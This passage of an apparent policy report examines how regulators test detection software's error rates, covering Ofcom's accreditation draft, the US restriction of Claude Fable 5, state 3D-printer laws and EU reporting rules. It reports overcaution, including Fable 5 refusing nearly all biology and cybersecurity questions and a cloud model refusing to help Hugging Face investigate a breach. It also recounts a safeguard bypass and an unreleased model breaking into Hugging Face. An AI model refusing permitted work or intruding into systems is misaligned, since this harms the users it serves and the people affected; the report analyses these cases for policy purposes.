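| 80 | 75% of questions | 80% of questions |
| 60 | 50% of questions | 60% of questions |
| 40 | 25% of questions | 40% of questions |

Under Ofcom's draft, a tool can pass the Robustness principle with notable limitations in half of its evidence. On the objective that covers deliberate evasion, it needs a top grade on only a quarter of the questions. The draft is still better than the watermark scorecard that Tamim and Khan tried, because it sets a minimum for each objective. In their scorecard, good documentation could fully make up for a detector that stopped detecting any watermarked text once it was reworded.

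Some developers can't supply certain evidence because they had no access to the training data or to the tool's inputs and outputs. If the accreditor accepts this explanation, it can leave the affected questions out of the score. It can do this for two of the three Fairness objectives, bias and data processing. A developer excused from both would be graded on Fairness only for how well people can understand the tool's decisions, and could pass without any evidence on whether the tool makes more mistakes with some groups than others.

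The developer first has to look for other ways to supply the evidence. But few organizations can lawfully handle child abuse images, so many developers may have a valid reason for not supplying it.

### A pass with limited test data

Ofcom published five sample questions for the Performance Metrics objective and warned that they are illustrative and may change. The questions cover the tool's overall performance, its handling of unusual cases, its performance over several months, the effect of different kinds of input (such as low-resolution images), and its confidence scores.

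On the first question, a developer earns 1 point for internal test results from "limited or non-diverse datasets". To earn 5 points, it needs independently verified results from large and representative tests, with false positives broken down by type of content and language where relevant.

Suppose a tool scores 1 on that question and 5 on each of the other four. Its total is 21 out of 25, or 84 out of 100, which is above the threshold of 80. Even a zero on the main question would leave it with exactly 80, enough to pass on points alone. A zero could mean that the developer submitted misleading results, though an accreditor would presumably have other grounds for refusing such an application.

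The other objectives give some protection. In the example below, each of the remaining Technical Performance objectives has four questions, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Objective | Grades | Score | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance Metrics | 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 84 | 80 |
| Dataset Quality | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Reproducible Performance | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 60 | 40 |
| Secondary Validation | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 60 | 40 |
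| Technical Performance as a whole | 53 points out of 85 | 62 | 60 |

The tool in the table passes even though its main performance results and three-quarters of its evidence on test data have notable limitations. If the last two objectives had the same grades as Dataset Quality, the principle would score only 53 and the tool would fail.

Few real tools would have this exact pattern of grades. Independent checks also earn better grades on the sample questions about unusual cases and confidence scores, so a developer with top grades on those questions has probably tested its tool properly. Still, the scoring allows a developer's weakest answer to be the one about how often its tool is wrong, and a standard of accuracy shouldn't depend on developers being consistent.

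### A rate to report, with no maximum

The Performance Metrics objective requires the developer to have evaluated its tool "against the false positive rate" and to submit the results. Ofcom doesn't say in the draft how low the rate has to be.

Suppose two developers each test a tool on a million varied, legal images, and an independent laboratory confirms the results. One tool wrongly flags 10 images, a false positive rate of 0.001%, and the other wrongly flags 50,000, a rate of 5%. Both could earn 5 points, because both developers have supplied robust and comprehensive evidence. The objective also requires the results to have informed a judgment that the tool suits its intended setting, so the accreditor might find the second tool unsuitable, but it could not cite a published maximum rate to support that decision.

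The draft doesn't require an upper bound on the rate either. Under the sample question, a developer would report the mean and variance of each measure. If a tool makes no mistakes in its tests, both are zero, whether the developer tested 100 images or 300,000. An upper bound would distinguish the two tests, since it would be about 3% for 100 images and 1 in 100,000 for 300,000. The top grade does require "statistically robust" results, which a strict accreditor could read as including a bound.

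The false positive rate is the only compulsory measure in the draft, which lists the miss rate among other relevant measures. The results must show that the tool can detect the content in question, so a tool that never flagged anything would fail. But the draft sets no maximum miss rate, so a developer could get a very low false positive rate by raising the threshold for flagging content, which would also make the tool miss more.

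Ofcom also decided against a separate accuracy standard for Welsh because it didn't consider one appropriate or proportionate. It will ask applicants which languages their tools support and use the answers when deciding whether to issue a notice.

Smith (2025) raises a related objection in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* to a proposal for codes of practice under which some large platforms would assess detection software themselves. Ofcom called the measure "principles-based", and Smith noted that it describes a process for evaluating software without setting "any concrete parameters" for how the software should operate. Human rights law requires restrictions on expression to be clear and certain. The numbers in the accreditation draft are grades for evidence, so a user can't learn from them how often a tool will wrongly remove a legal photograph.

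### Why Ofcom left out independent testing

Ofcom had consulted on two options. It eventually recommended the first, *audit-based assessment*, in which the accreditor grades the developer's own evidence. The second would have added *independent performance testing*, close to a black-box study, in which Ofcom or a third party ran all tools of the same type on the same data.

Ofcom gave cost as one reason for dropping the test. It also worried that the extra complexity would deter developers, who don't have to apply. If no tools were accredited, Ofcom couldn't order a service to use one. It therefore aimed for standards that were proportionate and "not unduly high".

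PUBLIC's estimates in the feasibility study give an idea of the cost.

| | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the scheme | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Running it, per year | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Independent testing makes the scheme about five times as expensive to set up and about twice as expensive to run. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants per accreditation period, so the extra set-up cost is about £12,000 to £190,000 per applicant. These figures are rough because PUBLIC had only seven survey responses on costs, along with 24 interviews and records of public spending on similar projects.

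Whether the cost deters developers depends on who pays it. If developers paid £190,000 each, a small company with an accurate tool might well be deterred. If the government paid, the extra £1 million to £7.5 million to set up the tests would be a modest sum for checking software that may scan the private messages of millions of people.

The legal difficulties are more serious. To measure misses, Ofcom would have needed formal agreements with the few organizations that may handle illegal images, and a very secure place to run the tests. Some of the people PUBLIC interviewed wanted the material kept on the tester's own premises in the UK, although the law doesn't forbid cloud storage.

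These problems are smaller for false positives, because measuring them requires only harmless material. PUBLIC treated that material as a separate category and noted that it could allow cheaper and more flexible arrangements. Ofcom could therefore have required an independent test of false positives alone and relied on developers' documents for misses. The test set would still need careful labelling and harmless items that closely resemble the targeted content, but it would cost less than the full test and avoid most of the legal problems.

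Another of Ofcom's arguments works against its own conclusion. Some respondents wanted all developers to use the same named datasets. Ofcom answered that it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether developers had run the tests honestly, without extra processing to improve the results. The same is true of the results that developers submit for the audit, and Ofcom can hardly be more confident about a test that the developer designed itself. Independent testing would largely solve this problem, but the audit rewards an independent check rather than requiring one.

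### What the respondents asked for

The National Crime Agency suggested using explicit ratios of benign to illegal material and testing different tools on the same datasets, including real abuse images, to build trust in the results. It also wanted tests to cover synthetic and partly synthetic images. It suggested that Ofcom might need to assess a company's whole detection process, because several tools together could give different results from one tool alone.

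Google asked Ofcom to allow a free choice of which measures to submit and to accept figures that companies already report under the EU's Digital Services Act. Ofcom agreed that those figures could be useful evidence, but kept the false positive rate compulsory. Google also wanted any outside accreditor to prove that it neither makes detection software nor has ties to a company that does.

X wanted tools to be evaluated continuously, including on X itself rather than on hypothetical services. It also opposed accrediting any tool for end-to-end encrypted services, whose operators can't read users' messages. It argued that scanning for specific content would compromise the encryption. Ofcom declined to rule out any type of technology in advance.

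Civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, called for a human rights impact assessment as part of accreditation. The Internet Society suggested as a model the framework that REPHRAIN, a UK research center, used to evaluate detection tools for encrypted services. Ofcom replied that its principles closely match that framework, except for the formal human rights assessment, which it prefers to carry out when it considers a notice. Respondents also warned that attackers might be able to reconstruct pictures from the fingerprints used in hash matching.

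Cyacomb, which makes detection software, suggested a less strict scheme in which Ofcom could accredit hash matching in general instead of each product. In forensic terms, the method's foundational validity would be enough. Ofcom refused because it wants evidence that each product's developer has taken steps to ensure the product is accurate. Ofcom was probably right, because two products that use the same method can have different thresholds and therefore different error rates.

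Two child protection charities, the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, wanted accreditation to become a respected public certificate, which might encourage developers to apply. Ofcom said accreditation means only that it could consider requiring a tool in a notice, not that it has approved or endorsed the tool.

### What the notice stage can and can't repair

Ofcom deferred many of these requests until it considers a notice for a particular service. The law then requires it to consider how common the illegal content is on that service, how serious the harm is, and what the provider already does about it. Ofcom must also weigh the effects on lawful expression, privacy and journalism, and consider whether something less intrusive would significantly reduce the content.

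It makes sense to leave part of the decision until then, because a tool's precision depends on the base rate of illegal images on the service that uses it. An order might be proportionate where these images are fairly common but clearly disproportionate where they are very rare, and an accreditor who doesn't know the service can't judge this.

Ofcom can also adjust the order to limit mistakes. It can consider requiring human moderators, for example, or name the database that a hash-matching tool must use. One respondent said that some existing databases contain images that don't belong there. If a database lists a harmless picture, even a perfectly accurate matching tool will flag it every time someone shares it.

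But the notice stage doesn't guarantee the missing test. Ofcom says in its guidance that it expects to look at evidence on the tool's false positive rate and will consider whether independent "compatibility testing" is appropriate. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to have regard to this guidance, but Ofcom can do so and still decide against a test, because it has only said it will consider one.

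A compatibility test could also be too small to be informative. If a tool wrongly flagged none of 3,000 harmless posts from the service, its false positive rate there could still be as high as 0.1%. Collecting a realistic sample of private messages would mean reading some of them before anyone had decided whether scanning them was justified.

If Ofcom doesn't run its own test, it has to rely on the evidence from accreditation. A developer may have passed accreditation with results from limited data, and Ofcom would then use the same results to judge whether an order is proportionate. If the false positive rate were 1% instead of the expected 0.1%, ten times as many users would be wrongly flagged, and Ofcom might not find out until after the notice had taken effect.

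### How the scheme compares with the forensic standard

The draft usefully adds objectives on evasion, updates and performance over time, which PCAST had little reason to ask for. A developer with top grades throughout would have evidence much like what PCAST wanted, from large and varied tests that an independent party had verified.

However, Ofcom gives extra points for things that PCAST considered essential. A tool can pass without an independent test, and Ofcom doesn't ask for a second study or an upper bound on the error rate. Many of the 16 objectives concern policies, procedures and documents, such as those for storing data or handling customer feedback. These matter for running software well, but PCAST didn't accept good professional practice as a substitute for measured error rates.

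Ofcom describes accreditation as a safeguard that Parliament included to reduce the risk of tools wrongly identifying legal content. An audit that neither limits nor independently checks the false positive rate is a weak safeguard against that risk. In Ofcom's defense, a modest standard is easier to accept at this stage because accreditation has no effect on users by itself. An accredited tool only becomes eligible for an order that Ofcom must justify separately, whereas a fingerprint method that passes PCAST's test can help to convict someone.

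Ofcom may be able to close the largest gap without changing the standards. If the final scoring matches the draft, the 80-point threshold is fixed, but Ofcom writes the questions and decides what earns a top grade. If it asked only three questions about performance metrics, a tool that earned two top grades and a single point on the third answer would score 73 and fail. To pass, a tool would need a top grade on all three, including the question that calls for independently verified results.

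## What proof of accuracy have US and EU rules asked for?

Ofcom's draft requires developers to report the false positive rate but sets no limit on it. US authorities have so far asked for less, at least in public. In June 2026 the US government restricted an AI model over a weakness in its safeguards. It then let the model return with a stricter classifier, but nobody published that classifier's false positive rate.

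### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Safeguards were therefore almost all that kept ordinary users from the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which Anthropic says exceeds that of all but the most skilled human experts.

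Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using them, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

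Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) called the arrangement "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

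Anthropic has never described the new classifier as a formal condition of release. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Since Anthropic needed approval before it could sell the model, the classifier it had agreed to add was hardly optional. Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic said what error rate, if any, the approval depended on.

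### What the public learned about accuracy

Anthropic's main figure is that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop reports "99.9%", which would be a much stronger claim because it allows 1 success in 1,000 attempts instead of 1 in 100. Anthropic's post is the better source for its claim.

The post doesn't give the number of attempts. If every attempt had failed, about 300 would support a 99% catch rate with 95% confidence, and a 99.9% rate would take about 3,000. Some attempts apparently succeeded, because Anthropic said that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide information, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. If five attempts had succeeded, supporting the 99% rate would take about 1,050 attempts.

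The main weakness is that Anthropic trained the classifier to recognize one technique and then measured how often it recognized that technique, which a larger test wouldn't fix. Testing on the same technique is needed to confirm that a repair works, but like the closed-set firearms studies, it leaves out the hard cases. A classifier could block 99% of attempts with the Amazon technique and still miss every attempt with a different one.

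The government's tests were broader. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't sell the model, so it is the closest in this case to the disinterested tester that PCAST wanted. But Anthropic didn't report how many hours the testing took, how many testers took part or any error rate. And if CAISI thought equally well of both versions, its judgment doesn't explain why the government restricted the first and approved the second.

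Anthropic admitted only that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before launch and found that it handed about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions, to an older model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

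Neither figure measures the June classifier's false positive rate. The Artificial Analysis test predates that classifier, and coding caused few of the handovers. Anthropic could have measured the change by comparing the old and new classifiers on the same past traffic. That would probably have taken a few days, and the government could have asked for the result before it lifted the controls.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

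Some of Fable 5's wrong-looking blocks are deliberate. In its July account of the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
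| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, reading security logs | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

As a safety margin, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Most of these are low-risk dual use, and some are benign. Anthropic wants the margin because a classifier can't place every request accurately, and some harmful requests look safer than they are. In effect, Anthropic has chosen a low threshold for blocking, so the classifier still catches most of these harmful requests.

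The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. If someone finds a way of wording requests that makes each one look slightly safer, a wide margin may mean that this unlocks only requests that were harmless to begin with. Anthropic says this was true of the Amazon technique because it led only to routine defensive work. Three less capable models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

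Anthropic did this testing itself and had strong reasons to want that result. But anyone with access to the Amazon report could check it by giving the same task to the other models, which are widely available.

The margin makes the false positive rate harder to define. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 security-related requests, of which 500 fall in the first two categories, 1,500 are low-risk dual use and 8,000 are benign. It blocks 900 of the low-risk dual-use requests and 160 of the benign ones. If both groups count as harmless, the false positive rate is 1,060 / 9,500, or 11%. If only the benign group counts, it is 160 / 8,000, or 2%. A company that counted only unintended blocks could report an even lower rate, because it meant to block the requests in the margin.

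A regulator can avoid this argument by asking for a separate block rate for each category. The definition doesn't matter for the June repair, because Anthropic said the extra blocks would fall on coding and debugging, and it lists debugging and secure coding as benign.

### Is one bypass enough to stop a model?

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Officials worried that people would get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced them that this was about to happen. If they were right, waiting for a careful study would have given attackers time to use the model for cyberattacks that couldn't be undone, whereas the government could lift a restriction later.

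That argument justifies a short stop even when the evidence is weak. It weakens as the stop continues, because it probably takes only days to answer the most important question, which is whether other models could already do the same thing. The restriction lasted 18 days and applied to every user.

Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the decision to lift the controls but said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. The Trump administration had issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June, a week before the release, but companies couldn't have known from it that one reported bypass would take a model off the market.

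If any jailbreak disqualified a model, every model would fail, and the government would in practice be choosing which failures to act on. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to December 2025. The Commerce Department never announced a ban on all jailbreaks or any other threshold, so other companies could only guess from what had happened to Anthropic.

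Anthropic's answer is a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor would use it as follows:

1. Score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. If the answer is no further, stop and record CJS-0.
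2. Score how many different tasks it works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw gets zero here.
3. Score how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack.
4. Score how easily an attacker could learn of it. A public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.
5. Add the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can raise this level, for instance if no quick repair is possible, but can't lower it.

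Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. By this reasoning, if other models could do everything in the Amazon report, the technique that took Fable 5 offline would score at or near CJS-0.

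The draft scale would let a regulator write a rule that companies can meet, such as "no unrepaired jailbreak at level 3 or above", which would be considerably better than an unstated threshold. But it has weaknesses as a basis for regulation. The companies whose products it would grade are writing it, and someone independent would have to do the scoring. Because the scale adds scores together, a jailbreak with extreme consequences but a narrow use could rank below one that is mediocre in every respect, unless the assessor remembers to raise the level. The scale also measures severity against the available tools, so a jailbreak's severity falls whenever a competitor releases a more capable model, even if attacks become more common as a result.

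The scale also measures only how serious a miss is and leaves out the harmless requests that a fix will block.

Anthropic has also promised to give the government early access to some of its most capable models and their safeguards, and to share new safeguards so the government can test them independently. These commitments are voluntary, and none mentions false positives. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer.

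### New York's printer law

New York's 3D printer law gives the state much more time to gather evidence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 May 2026 as part of the budget, which LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) lists as Chapter 55. The detailed requirements are in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026).

The state must convene a working group within 90 days of the law taking effect. Its members must include experts in 3D printing, AI, firearms regulation, public safety and consumer products. The group has a year to recommend minimum performance standards, the state then has nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban starts one year after that. If the requirement took effect on signing and everyone used all the time allowed, the ban would begin in late May 2029. It would start later, or never, if the group decided the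 technology wasn't feasible.

The group has to consider accuracy, because its recommendations must cover "minimum performance standards" for the detection software. But the law doesn't mention false positives, independent testing or a maximum error rate. The only error it addresses directly is people evading the software, which the group must recommend safeguards against.

The law also makes blocking the default. A printer may print a file only after the software has evaluated it and determined that it isn't a gun file, so the printer has to refuse any file the software can't read or can't decide on. A fair test should therefore count every undecided harmless file as a false positive.

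New York may build a library of gun blueprints, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with software developers. The library would help them train their software, but the state would need to withhold some designs for testing, because files the developers had already seen would make a poor test. Catching all of 300 unseen, unrelated designs would support a miss rate of at most about 1%. Catching variations on a few popular guns would be much weaker evidence.

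The law does not provide for a matching library of harmless objects, which is needed to measure false positives. In an Associated Press report on the law, Lieb (2026) gives two likely examples of false positives from Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A plain pipe might look like a gun part, and an S-shaped wall hook might look like a device that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. A useful test set would have thousands of such objects. If none of 3,000 were wrongly refused, the upper bound on the false positive rate for lookalikes would be 0.1%.

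### Can the printer software work?

Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which makes software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that "geometric search is mature" and ready for this job. Searching for similar shapes may well be mature, but the law requires the harder task of telling a gun part from a harmless object of nearly the same shape. Chultarsky didn't give an error rate for that task.

Skeptics haven't measured the software's accuracy either. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere, although the association supports the legislation. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) compared blocking gun prints to copy protection, which also tries to stop general-purpose machines from doing particular things, and concluded that it "just won't work". The EFF argued that a gun needs only a few simple mechanical functions, which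 an unlimited number of designs can perform. Software that looks for looser resemblances to catch more of these designs will also block more lawful prints.

The best reply is one Farrar reports in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Supporters expect most would-be gun makers to give up if a downloaded design doesn't print, so the software can be worthwhile even if a determined expert always gets past it.

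A regulator could test that claim by measuring how many common, unmodified gun files the software blocks and how long an ordinary user takes to alter one so that it prints. But the argument supports a lenient limit only on misses. Even software meant to stop only casual gun makers would need a very low false positive rate, because almost everything people print is harmless.

### What California removed from its bill

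California came close to requiring error rates. Early versions of its printer bill, AB 2047, would have had the state certify detection software, while later ones let manufacturers attest to their own compliance, according to bill digests published by CalMatters. The June 2026 version would have required performance standards to include "acceptable false-positive and false-negative rates", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. It also called for minimum standards for how developers test for evasion.

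The June version barred the standards from requiring a miss rate of zero. This was sensible, and it addressed the problem that the Fable 5 restriction had just exposed. If a law requires software to catch everything, manufacturers must either stop selling or block almost anything that resembles a gun.

By the end of August, legislators had replaced all this with a requirement to wait for an industry standard. The Assembly passed the final text 60 to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), and the governor signed it on 26 September. The enacted text on GovBuddy requires "minimum performance standards" but doesn't mention false positives, misses or independent tests.

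The state's Department of Justice must begin checking by July 2027 whether the standards body ASTM International has published a suitable standard. Once it finds one that shows the technology is feasible, it has two years to issue its own requirements, and the sales ban starts a year after it issues them. If it found such a standard in July 2027 and took the full two years, the ban would start around July 2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

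*Leading the Way*, by Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored the bill, presents this timetable as a way to get advice from industry, engineers and academics while limiting disruption to lawful printing. Waiting for evidence that the technology works is better than requiring it first and testing it afterward. But a technically feasible tool may not be accurate enough. A tool that blocks 95% of gun files and 5% of harmless ones is feasible, but few hobbyists would put up with it.

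The deleted clause in the June version would have set clear limits on both types of error, but manufacturers would have certified their own printers. A company could therefore have claimed to meet the limits without an independent test. The final law still allows self-certification.

Two other parts of California's final law may help with testing. One exempts people from civil liability for distributing gun-printing code if they do so solely to develop or test blocking technology. This makes it much easier to assemble harmful test cases for printers than for child abuse detection, where possessing the images is itself usually a crime. The other is a list of forbidden items that is somewhat shorter than New York's. Both lists cover firearms, including their frames and receivers, and devices that turn a gun into a machine gun, but New York's adds any other "major component of a firearm". Fewer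 harmless shapes should resemble the items on California's list, although the wall hook is still a problem.

California's department may also adopt standards from another state, so if New York's working group sets limits for both kinds of error, those limits could apply in both states. If the group ignores false positives, California will have to get its standard elsewhere or write its own.

### Published error rates in the EU

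Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that moderate content automatically to publish a report at least once a year that includes "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Small companies are generally exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and give the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language. The Act doesn't require platforms to scan everything their users post, and it forbids national authorities from imposing a general duty to do so.

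The early reports were hard to compare because they came in different formats, so the European Commission introduced common templates. Companies had to publish their first reports using these templates in early 2026.

Platforms must also accept users' complaints free of charge for at least six months after removing a post or suspending an account, and they may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions aren't binding. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse.

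These figures help track one platform over time, but they can't replace a test. The Act doesn't define the "rate of error", and a platform could calculate it in several ways. Suppose users post 50 million harmless items and the software removes 100,000 items, including 20,000 harmless ones. Only 2,000 users appeal, and the platform restores 1,000 items.

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
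|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 1,000 / 2,000 | 50% |
| Wrong removals as a share of removals | 20,000 / 100,000 | 20% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 1,000 / 100,000 | 1% |
| Wrong removals as a share of harmless items (the false positive rate) | 20,000 / 50,000,000 | 0.04% |

All four figures describe the same software over the same period. The two based on appeals depend heavily on whether users complain, so a platform could lower its reversal rate by making the complaint form harder to find. The other two require the platform to check a random sample of removals, including uncontested ones. Comparisons between companies are of little use unless every company used the same formula and sampling method, so Google's suggestion that Ofcom accept these figures would have helped only if Ofcom also asked how each company had produced them.

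None of the four includes misses, either. A platform could improve all of them by removing only the most obvious violations.

The EU's temporary rule on scanning private messages for child abuse material is more specific about false positives. As adopted in 2021, it requires companies that choose to scan to publish a yearly report giving the number and ratio of false positives for each technology. They must also use technology reliable enough to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible". This sets no fixed limit on the error rate, so a company whose technology has a high error rate can still comply if no better technology exists.

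In its first review of the scheme, in December 2023, the Commission found large differences in what companies reported and concluded that the data were insufficient to show whether the scanning was proportionate.

Complaints are an even less reliable measure of errors here than for public posts, because people may never find out that a family photograph was wrongly flagged and sent to a reviewer.

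### The rules side by side

| Case or law | Who tests | Which error | Maximum | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 release | Anthropic and CAISI | Misses, mainly on one known technique | None announced | Catch rate of over 99%; no false positive rate |
| New York printer law | Not yet decided | Left to the working group, apart from evasion | None yet | The performance standards, once they exist |
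| California printer law | Possibly the manufacturer itself | Left to ASTM and the state | None yet | The performance standards, once they exist |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform | An undefined "rate of error" | None | Error indicators, complaints and reversals, once or twice a year |
| EU message-scanning rule | The company that scans | False positives | None, but as low as possible | Number and ratio of false positives, every year |

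The two EU rules require companies to publish error figures for software they chose to use. The US measures can keep a product off the market if it lacks an approved safeguard, but none requires anyone to publish the safeguard's false positive rate. A required safeguard needs better evidence than optional software, because a platform can switch off its moderation software if it discovers a bad error rate, while a printer manufacturer would have to stop selling printers in New York to drop a required safeguard.

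## Who pays for each kind of error?

When a 3D printer refuses a harmless design, its owner loses some time and the manufacturer loses almost nothing. When it fails to block a working gun part, the person who gets shot may never have owned a printer. The company that sets the threshold bears only a small part of the harm from either error.

| Who | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
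| Blocked user | Lost time, a worse answer or an unfinished job | Usually none |
| Wrongly reported user | Loss of an account, loss of privacy, perhaps a police investigation | Usually none |
| Reviewers and police | Hours spent on harmless items | Investigating the crime afterward |
| Provider | Complaints, lost customers, review staff | Fines, lawsuits, perhaps a ban on its product |
| People whom misuse harms | Delay, if the blocked user was protecting them | Injury, abuse, financial loss or death |

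The last group can suffer from both kinds of error. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate and the model refused. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, but this delayed their response to the attack.

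### A threshold based on costs

Suppose an item has a probability p of being harmful. If the classifier flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false positive), because the flag is a mistake only if the item is harmless. If the classifier lets it through, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Flagging is cheaper when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false positive)

which rearranges to

p > C(false positive) / (C(false positive) + C(miss))

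The right threshold for flagging depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false positive. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the classifier should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

The table applies the rule to three responses, using invented costs and assuming that each miss costs $10,000.

| Response to a flag | Cost if the user is innocent | Respond when the chance of harm exceeds |
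|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | $2 | 0.02% |
| Account closure | $2,000 | 17% |
| Police report | $100,000 | 91% |

The classifier in the base-rate example had a precision of 1.9%. With errors weighted this way, an average flag from it would justify refusing the request but not closing the account or calling the police. A provider that uses one threshold for all three responses will set it wrong for at least two of them.

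The rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one, so the provider has to label a sample of real traffic at each score. If 3% of the items that score about 0.8 are harmful, a score of 0.8 justifies a refusal but no stronger action.

### When a miss could be catastrophic

Now suppose the classifier screens for requests for help with biological weapons, and a miss costs $10 billion. The probability of harm that justifies refusing a request falls to 2 in 10 billion. To show that some type of request was safer than that, a tester would need about 15 billion examples of it, none of them harmful, so in practice the provider would block everything remotely related to biology.

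The threshold for a police report falls to just under 1 in 100,000. The base rate in the earlier example was 1 in 100,000, so under this rule the provider would report people at random, without reading what they wrote.

This absurd result comes from assuming that every harmful request leads to the harm and that a flag always prevents it. A better version replaces C(miss) with h × s × C(miss), where h is the chance that an answered request would lead to the harm and s is the share of that harm that the flag prevents. If one in a million people who send such requests would carry out an attack, and nine in ten of those could get the same help elsewhere, the expected cost of a miss is $10 billion × 0.000001 × 0.1, or $1,000. The threshold for a refusal then rises to 0.2%.

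Nobody knows h well, but testers can learn something about s by giving the same task to other models, as Anthropic did with the technique behind the Fable 5 restriction. Much weaker models could also do that task, so s was close to zero and blocking it protected almost nobody. In biology, Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. If so, s is much higher there and the case for broad blocking is stronger. Anthropic made that assessment itself, so a regulator should have someone else repeat it.

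For the heavier responses, s should include only the additional harm they prevent. If a refusal has already kept dangerous instructions from someone, a police report helps only if the police would stop that person from trying elsewhere.

The rule also assumes that all harms can be measured on one scale and that it doesn't matter who bears them. It treats 50,000 people losing $2 each as equivalent to one innocent person enduring a police investigation valued at $100,000, though many people would consider the investigation far worse. A regulator can at least check whether the exact figure matters. If a miss is valued at $10,000, valuing a false police report at $1 million instead of $100,000 raises the threshold from 91% to 99%, and either threshold rules out reports based on weak evidence.

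An estimate of $2 per refusal doesn't fit everyone affected. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. If a classifier had blocked that work, the false positive would also have harmed patients.

### Accusing the innocent and missing the guilty

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the cost rule gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%, the same as for the police report above.

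Anthropic took nearly the opposite view when it blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". If a miss is a million times as bad as a refusal, the classifier should refuse any query with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

These views mostly apply to different decisions. Blackstone was writing about punishment, and a refusal doesn't punish or accuse anyone. A provider can therefore refuse a request on slight suspicion and still need strong evidence before it reports the sender.

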